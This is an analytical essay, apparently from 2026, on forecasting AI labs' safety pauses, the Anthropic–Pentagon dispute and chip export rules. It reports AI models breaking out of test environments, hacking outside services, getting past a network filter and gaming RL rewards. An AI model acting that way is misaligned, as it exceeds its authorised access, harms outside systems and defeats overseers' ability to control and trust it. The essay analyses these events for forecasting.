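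The older of the two main forecasts comes from Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), a question on a website that pools its users' probability estimates. The answer would be yes if at least one of the three labs announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size and gave safety as the reason. The median forecast of 81 Metaculus users was 4% in January 2025, 2.5% in June and 0.1% in November, and none of the labs made such an announcement by the deadline. The November forecast was also low, at 0.5%, for Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), a question about whether labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026.

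Much of the decline in the pause forecast came from there being less of the year left. A forecaster who spread a 4% chance evenly over 2025 would have had about 2% left in mid-June and 0.5% in mid-November. Users therefore seem to have kept roughly the same view until the summer and become more sceptical afterwards. Some people thought a pause was more likely. A copy of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, stood at 12% at one point (*Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*).

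In December 2024, Kalshi, an exchange where people trade with real money, opened a broader contract on whether xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. In early June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the contract at 13%, and ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) then listed it at 10%.

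The two questions set very different bars. Under the full terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, halting work on a single model is enough, and so is halting any other AI research. On Metaculus, a lab had to stop every run above some size. Neither question set a minimum length. Almost any pause that met the Metaculus criteria would also meet Kalshi's, but a lab could meet Kalshi's by stopping one small experiment for a day. In January 2026, a user complained on Kalshi's page that the question was weird, because companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. (The comment survives in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*.)

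If that user was right, 10% was far too low for the literal wording. Traders may have been betting on whether the *New York Times* would report a pause, since Kalshi's short summary of the rules lists that newspaper as the source for verifying the outcome. The full terms also accept the labs' own releases. The 10% also didn't represent the considered view of many people, because ClearMarket counted only four dollars of trading in the previous 24 hours. The broadest question, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, also counted delayed releases and stood at 25% that spring, but only three people had traded on it.

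### What OpenAI stopped

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI considers RL on its most advanced models among its riskiest work, because a model may have access to tools and networks while it learns.

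In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then reviewed each job and decided which could restart. OpenAI also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products.

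OpenAI's second reason for caution was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the hack. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the model did meet the threshold. The company had restarted the large RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

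This put OpenAI in almost the same position as the invented lab with the dangerous model. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks and then restricted it, reserving the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of testers. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April over its model Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic gave around forty companies access instead of releasing the model publicly. In both cases, an analyst looking only at incentives would have correctly ruled out a complete stop and a full release. To predict whether OpenAI would delay or restrict Astra, the analyst would also have had to specify a date, because OpenAI delayed it in August and restricted it in September.

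On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other work in which those models used tools. As worded, the pause did not cover less capable models. The company set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. In November, Business Standard reported, OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

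OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

### What Anthropic stopped

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some training for several weeks. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier RL environments for those models while engineers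 built software to detect and block escape attempts. By the time of the post, the tests and most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for staff to review them by hand. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the post, describes the RL pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic had reported the first incidents on 30 July, so the several weeks of paused training probably included 14 August. The company's two statements are compatible if "a pause on its most capable models" means stopping all work on them. But a forecaster who took the first statement at face value would have concluded that Anthropic was not pausing anything.

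The same post disclosed two earlier halts. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards, for instance by writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. In April, the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic fears could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. When Kalshi traders put the chance of a lab pausing for safety reasons at 10% in June, a lab had arguably already done so on a literal reading of the market's terms, though almost nobody outside Anthropic knew.

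The largest delay came in the autumn. On 30 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had postponed pretraining of the company's next model from November to January to give staff time to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He had also introduced a 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help with safety research but not with research on more capable successors. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that draws on Amodei's words.

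Amodei announced all this in the second of two essays on the pace of AI. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In the second essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law limiting the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build more capable AI models. The law would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

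### Google and Meta

Google did not visibly slow down. By Freedom Bunker's count, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Meta's record is mixed. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI. But in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

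Releases are poor evidence of what happens in training. A lab can launch a model that it finished months ago while its current training is paused. Anthropic disclosed its April pause only at the end of August, so Google may also have paused something without disclosing it. Outsiders can say only that Google announced no comparable pause.

### Which of these was "a pause"?

The table applies the two forecasting questions to these decisions. The Metaculus question's deadline had passed by then, so the last column shows how its wording would have applied in 2026. All the answers are judgements based on the questions' wording, and a referee might disagree with some of them.

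| Decision | Length | Any pause of training or research (Kalshi) | All runs above a certain size (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts some RL, summer | Two weeks | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI holds back its largest RL run | Until 28 August | Yes | Arguable |
| Anthropic halts riskier RL environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | Yes | No |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | No end date given | Yes | Arguable |
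| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Indefinite | Arguable | No |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Probably | Arguable |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | 14 days for each new model | Arguable | No |

The arguable cases in the last column depend on small details, so users might still be disagreeing about the answer if Metaculus had repeated its question for 2026. OpenAI held back its largest run while smaller ones continued, which could count as pausing everything above a certain size. But the company didn't describe it as a rule about size, and it had other large models in training. The September pause applied to the most capable models, which usually but not necessarily have the largest training runs.

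The August announcements seem to settle the question on Kalshi, whose rules close the contract early once the event has occurred. It is unclear whether Kalshi has paid out or how far the price rose beforehand. Expectations had begun to shift by 30 July, when the newsletter essay *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* suggested that prediction markets might be showing early signs of one. Its writer had long doubted that governments would do much to slow AI.

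If the answer is yes, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81. The 13% forecast scores about 0.76, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The 4% forecast on Metaculus scores 0.0016, because the forecast event did not happen before the deadline. These scores don't show that Metaculus users are better forecasters than Kalshi traders, because the traders' question had a condition that was easier to meet and a later deadline.

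A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence of a bad forecast. Someone who always says 10% scores 0.81 when the event occurs and 0.01 when it doesn't, while someone who always says 40% scores 0.36 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who says 10% does better on average if such events occur less than a quarter of the time. Whether 10% was a mistake depends on how often a group of four labs would interrupt some research for safety reasons over seven months, and the halts in February and April suggest that this was not rare.

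### Why they paused

The summer's incidents explain the timing of the first pauses well. OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic paused its tests and training after finding that its own models had broken into real systems. But Axios reported that every major AI lab had disclosed cyber incidents by mid-August, and only these two announced that they had halted training in response. The incidents also can't explain November, if Amodei's account is accurate.

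The need for security repairs explains which work OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer. They mainly stopped work in which a model could run code, use tools or reach the internet, and they restarted it as engineers added barriers and monitoring. If they had wanted to slow AI progress in general, they would probably have stopped pretraining too. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means labs taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. If she is right, forecasters could estimate how long a pause will last by asking engineers how long the repairs will take.

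Some of the repairs also made commercial sense. An environment with a broken task or a loophole wastes computing power and may teach a model to cheat, which both customers and safety researchers dislike. Part of Anthropic's April freeze was ordinary quality control. The summer pauses were more expensive. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These are the company's own claims, and it benefits from appearing to make sacrifices, but the September pause is hard to explain as a way to save money.

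Pressure from employees is harder to assess. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that both companies endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused, and its head of safety systems had already left.

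The fear of losing staff probably made a pause more attractive. But the letter's signatories asked for government action, not for a particular lab to stop, and OpenAI had begun shutting work down as soon as the hack came to light. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but those companies announced no similar halt. Since Anthropic's leaders signed alongside their employees, it is also unclear from the letter who was pressing whom.

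The expectation of regulation explains the November delay better than the August pause. A lab that wanted credit from politicians in the summer would have announced its pause at once, yet Anthropic waited until most of its RL had resumed. OpenAI did tell the White House that it was delaying Astra, and both companies had to deal with a voluntary federal review. In November, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in the same essay as his proposals for legislation, and said he hoped the company's measures would be useful to others. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that such rules would let the biggest labs write the law and shut others out. If he is right, a delay would be a small sacrifice for the influence gained, but six weeks is a lot of time to give up when nobody knows whether Congress will act.

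Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In July, Accrue's *Will OpenAI IPO by August 31 2026?* showed a market price of about 70% for an OpenAI listing by the end of the year. An upcoming listing could push a lab toward or away from a delay, because investors dislike delayed products but would dislike a second break-in more. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, as the photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) shows, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. He may have waited until the shares had been sold, or he may just have finished his essay that week.

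OpenAI's own promise also deserves some credit. When Astra appeared to reach the Critical level, OpenAI slowed its development as the Preparedness Framework required, a rare case of a lab having to act on a promise that was hard to keep. But the promise may not have caused the slowdown. Lena Park reported on the website Forkast that Altman had told a podcast audience on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace its development, so he seems to have favoured slowing down before the framework required it. OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework.

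### What a forecaster could have known in June

A forecaster in June could not have used the hack, the letter or Astra's test results, which all came later. Anthropic's halts in February and April were still secret. The forecaster did know that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public in April, that OpenAI had treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity since February, and that OpenAI's framework required restraint at the next level. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had also called for mandatory testing and for government powers to restrict dangerous deployments, according to Business Standard. Both companies' plans to sell shares were widely known.

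These facts suggested that trouble over cybersecurity was coming, but not when. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster saw a 60% chance that at least one of the four labs would interrupt some training for safety reasons before 2027, a 70% chance that a lab that did so would announce it, and a 60% chance that Kalshi would count the announcement as a pause. Multiplying these gives about 25%. To get 10% with the same second and third estimates, the first would have to fall to 24%, which looks low for four labs, one of which had just judged a model too dangerous to release publicly. But such numbers are easy to choose after the event, and a forecaster in June might have put all three lower.

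Some people expected roughly the right kind of response. In spring 2026, a commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagined Anthropic finding that its safeguards were failing while it held a two-month lead. The commenter accepted that the company would have to delay, but expected it to try the cheapest repairs before stopping any training runs. Instead, both labs shut down their riskiest work first and repaired it afterwards, though most of their other work continued throughout. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Ad hoc decisions are also hard to forecast, because outsiders have no rule to apply.

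### Do short pauses fit a race?

A theorist who thinks that competition drives the labs can reply that these events are consistent with that view. Competition hurts labs that fall behind, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped long enough to fall far behind. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and customers could still buy its products in the meantime. Anthropic imposed a waiting period of 14 days on itself while asking Congress to impose at least 60 on everyone. One would expect this from a company that can accept a short delay alone but wants its rivals to be bound by any longer one.

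This reply has real support. Models of the race imply that a lab in a close contest will rarely stop alone for long, and through November 2026 neither lab had clearly done so. A forecaster who relied on these models in June would have been right to consider a year-long unilateral halt very unlikely.

The later pauses are harder for theory to explain. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. He also announced the delay while Google was releasing one model after another, whereas the volunteers in the race experiment tended to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. OpenAI's September pause had no end date, so its managers could not have known how far they would fall behind.

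OpenAI may well have feared another break-in more than it feared losing ground, which would make the pause a sensible competitive move. But to predict the pause, someone would have had to estimate before September how much damage OpenAI's managers expected from another break-in. Without such an estimate, the same theory would have explained a decision to keep training just as easily.

The argument also changes the meaning of "race". In Roussel and colleagues' two-option model, a lab that halts its best models fits "pause" better than "race". If two weeks without RL now counts as racing, the theorist has reclassified the decision after seeing the result. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are more like the labs because they can slow down without stopping, but their model often leaves the choice open too.

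For a fair test, the theorist would have to specify the length of a pause in advance. Suppose someone had predicted in June that no leading lab would hold back its main training for more than four weeks unless its rivals did the same. OpenAI's two-week halt would have been consistent with this prediction, and Anthropic's November delay would have refuted it. A six-month limit would have been consistent with every pause announced by the end of November, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict whether either lab would stop training at all that summer.

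## Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the pledge to pause. The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted Anthropic to lift its last two limits on what the military may do with Claude. Amodei refused, and within days the government had blacklisted the company. Anthropic's leaders dropped one promise and kept another in the same week, which offers some evidence about which promises a forecaster should believe. The government's choice among its several options can be examined in the same way.

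### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the conflict that followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

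In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. For three months, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft wording.

Amodei mainly argued that Claude was not ready. He thought it was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose. Better models might one day remove the worry about reliability without changing that purpose.

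The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Michael stated in court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Such an arrangement would worry any commander. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) stressed the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic answered that it had never sought a say in operations and had offered contract wording to that effect. Its willingness to discuss exceptions suggests that the two limits were less absolute than its public statements implied.

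At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage government systems. No American company had ever received it. He also threatened to cut Anthropic off from the military's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

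### What each side could do

The table lists the main options on the eve of the deadline.

| Option | What incentives implied | What earlier statements implied |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** accept | Keeps the contract and ends the threat, but may anger staff and some customers | Unlikely, because its military terms had always contained the two limits |
| Accept with changed wording | Keeps the contract and lets both sides claim success | Possible, because the two sides were trading drafts |
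| Refuse | Loses the contract and risks much wider harm | Likely, because Amodei had called for "bright red lines" in a January essay |
| Withdraw | Loses the contract but may avoid the blacklist | Possible, because Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change supplier |
| **Government:** renegotiate | Keeps Claude, but encourages other suppliers to ask for limits | Unlikely after Hegseth's January order |
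| Drop the contract | Ends the dispute at the cost of replacing Claude | Possible, because Hegseth said he had many other vendors |
| Designate | Warns other suppliers, but invites a lawsuit | Hegseth had threatened it |
| Compel supply | Keeps Claude without limits, but invites a lawsuit | Hegseth had threatened it |

Anthropic had a commercial reason to compromise on wording. It expected annual public-sector revenue to reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years, and a vague clause might have saved that business without Anthropic openly giving in. The balance of power also favoured compromise, since few companies can comfortably defy their own government. Amodei's statements suggested that Anthropic would refuse, but the company had just withdrawn its best-known promise, so a forecaster had some reason to discount them.

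The Pentagon's incentives were less clear. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That gave the Pentagon a reason to renegotiate, or at least to phase Claude out slowly. But a buyer with several suppliers may gain by punishing one to deter the others. If Anthropic could keep its limits and lose only a contract, Google or xAI might ask for limits too.

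An analyst could therefore have used the government's incentives to justify almost any of its four options. Hegseth's threat was a better guide to what it would do, because once Anthropic had refused to give in, backing down would have weakened his position with every other supplier. But the two actions he had threatened were hard to reconcile, since designating Claude implied that it was too dangerous to use, while compelling its supply implied that the government could not do without it.

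### What they did

On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that it would sue.

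On 3 March, Hegseth signed two formal designations under separate laws. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from military systems. Yet officials still sought a deal with the company after the ban, and wrote that "we are very close here". The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By November, Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

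Within about a week, the government had dropped the contract, designated the company, threatened to compel its help and carried on negotiating. A forecaster who had divided 100% probability among the four options would not have known which one to score. Separate questions about each option would have been better, such as whether Hegseth would sign a formal designation by the end of March. Anthropic's choice is almost as hard to classify, because Amodei refused the terms while offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

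### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the ban on 26 March. Her order (Lin, 2026) still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and change supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The first law, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. She also thought that officials who feared sabotage were unlikely to have threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, or to have kept negotiating.

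In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation 2–1.

The second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but considered motive irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,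 did not think the law allows the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

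Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Calculating a base rate would also require counting the similar rulings that the full court left alone.

### What the markets expected

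Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a newsletter column on forecasting, collected prediction market prices a few days after Hegseth's announcement. Both sides had made their choices by then, so the prices test only forecasts of the consequences.

Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of lasting. The columnist thought Anthropic was likely to win in court because the government planned to keep using Claude for six months and had signed a similar contract with OpenAI. Lin did cite the continued dealings with Anthropic against the government, but the appeals court upheld the second designation.

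Whether 28% was a good forecast depends on what counts as sticking. If one designation still being in force in late November counts, the Brier score is (0.28 − 1)², or about 0.52, which is worse than the score for a 50% forecast. If the question concerned only the designation under section 3252, which Lin struck down, the score is about 0.08.

The column appeared before the Pentagon had formally adopted either designation, so traders had little reason to expect two. If a trader had known about both, given each a 28% chance of surviving, and treated the two cases as independent, the chance that at least one survived would have been 1 − 0.72², or 48%. The cases shared many facts, so the actual chance would have been somewhat lower, but a second legal route still improved the government's odds.

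Traders predicted the damage to the company more accurately. The market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the announcement, then recovered within days. Its estimate of the chance that the company would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

Reports of Anthropic's value when its shares began trading in November range from about $1.27 trillion (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*) to "almost $2 trillion" (CNBC), all far above $500 billion. The 83% forecast therefore scores about 0.03. Traders were right that the company would survive, but they underestimated its value by more than half. Anthropic might have been worth more without the blacklist, so the high valuation doesn't show that the blacklist was harmless. The company claims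 to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

### Why this promise held

The obvious explanation is that refusing put less of Anthropic's business at risk than a long pause in training, which would have endangered all of it. The columnist guessed that government contracts made up about 5% of the business and work for defence contractors another 5%. If refusing meant losing the first 5% for certain and the second only if the designation stuck, and the chance of that was 28%, the expected loss was 5% + 0.28 × 5%, or 6.4%. Anthropic could also have changed its mind and signed a week later, whereas a lab that pauses cannot recover the lost time.

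But this estimate relies on a narrow reading of the law. Hegseth's reading would have forced Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, to choose between Anthropic and the military. The columnist thought Anthropic could not have remained a leading lab without them. Amodei had three days to weigh that danger. Anthropic argued on the day of the announcement that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban, and the government's lawyer later conceded that this part of his post had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The low cost explains the refusal only if Anthropic's leaders were already fairly confident in February that Hegseth lacked this authority.

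The clarity of the line probably mattered too. Anyone could tell whether Anthropic had accepted the two uses by Friday at five, but the company's own tests of its models determined whether the old scaling policy required a pause. Anthropic was free to rewrite both commitments, and had already removed most limits from its military terms during the talks. But it could not quietly change the last two limits, because Hegseth's deadline would have made any change a public surrender.

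The response of staff and customers is weaker evidence, partly because it came after Amodei had decided. Claude rose from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first on the weekend after the refusal, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The reaction was also mixed. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with fears and doubts, and some cancelled contracts. Many of Anthropic's staff and supporters had also cared about the pause pledge, but that did not save it. Staff and supporters may protect a promise only when they can easily see it being broken.

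Anthropic's promise held even though rivals stood to gain from its restraint. OpenAI signed a contract within days, and by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But the rivals gained a customer, while a long pause might have given them the lead in AI.

Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge by arguing that others would carry on anyway. It could have made the same argument about surveillance, since the Pentagon could get surveillance tools elsewhere. But that would not have answered its objection to putting Claude in charge of a weapon, because a rival's contract does not make Claude any safer in that role.

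A simpler explanation is that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon without changing anything, because the two limits were already in force and it only had to avoid signing something new. Keeping the pause pledge, however, might have required it to stop training. Allison's rule that organisations tend to carry on as before would have predicted both outcomes, and a forecaster could have applied it in advance. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from those based on how clear each promise was or how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping it. A better test would be a clear promise that a lab could keep without losing much, but only by stopping something it is already doing.

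### The contract OpenAI signed

Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. OpenAI reached an agreement and Anthropic did not, but how much their terms differed is disputed. Astral Codex Ten calls OpenAI's contract "substantially similar" to the one Anthropic wanted, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic's terms had been workable. But Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if OpenAI's contract followed the January order, it contained the clause that Anthropic had rejected.

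The contracts could look alike but allow different kinds of surveillance. Suppose one forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and another allows all lawful uses and adds that the Pentagon will not conduct illegal surveillance. If an agency may lawfully buy the location records of millions of people, the second contract lets it analyse them with AI, while the first might not. Amodei complained that the law has such gaps. The government's lawyers would settle doubtful cases under the second contract, while the supplier would have some say under the first. Hegseth objected to the supplier having that say when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power".

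Anthropic's terms are still in dispute. Michael told CNBC in November that the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development, but according to the court record, it had given up all but two of its limits.

The two firms also faced somewhat different pressures. Anthropic was defending terms it already had, while OpenAI had a chance to win a rival's business. After blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude, which may have made it more flexible with OpenAI.

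If the terms were similar, the Pentagon punished one supplier and signed with another for reasons that had little to do with the contract. Michael's memorandum supports this reading, because it gives Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrusting the company. A forecaster would have needed to know how well the people involved got along. If the terms were very different, two companies with similar products and investors responded differently to the same demand, and a forecaster would have needed to know what each company's leaders were unwilling to sell.

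## American chip exports to China

The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI may have depended partly on how well a few people got along. Personalities should matter less in a rivalry between great powers. Waltz and Mearsheimer built their theories to explain such rivalries, and the United States and China fit those theories well because each fears that the other will pull ahead in a technology with military uses. If position and incentives can predict any government's choices about AI, they should predict how Washington controls exports of the chips that Chinese labs need.

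AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. Between 2022 and 2026, American officials banned sales of advanced chips to China, then licensed and taxed some of them, then tightened the rules again, while the balance of power between the two countries shifted much more slowly.

### Four years of changing rules

Most of the dates below come from Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The H20 dates come from Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

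| Date | Decision in Washington |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 2023 | It extends the limits to chips designed to fall just below them |
| January 2025 | It announces a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declines to enforce in May |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China |
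| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, almost six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese buyers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets the terms for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | The administration restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres |

Until January 2026, American officials refused applications to export H200 chips to China by default. They then began to judge each application individually, under terms that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China. Chinese customers had to be screened, and sales to them could not reduce the supply to American customers. Shipments to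 China could not exceed half the number that went to customers in the United States, a fairly generous cap that allowed Chinese customers up to a third of the combined total.

Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

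### Two structural arguments

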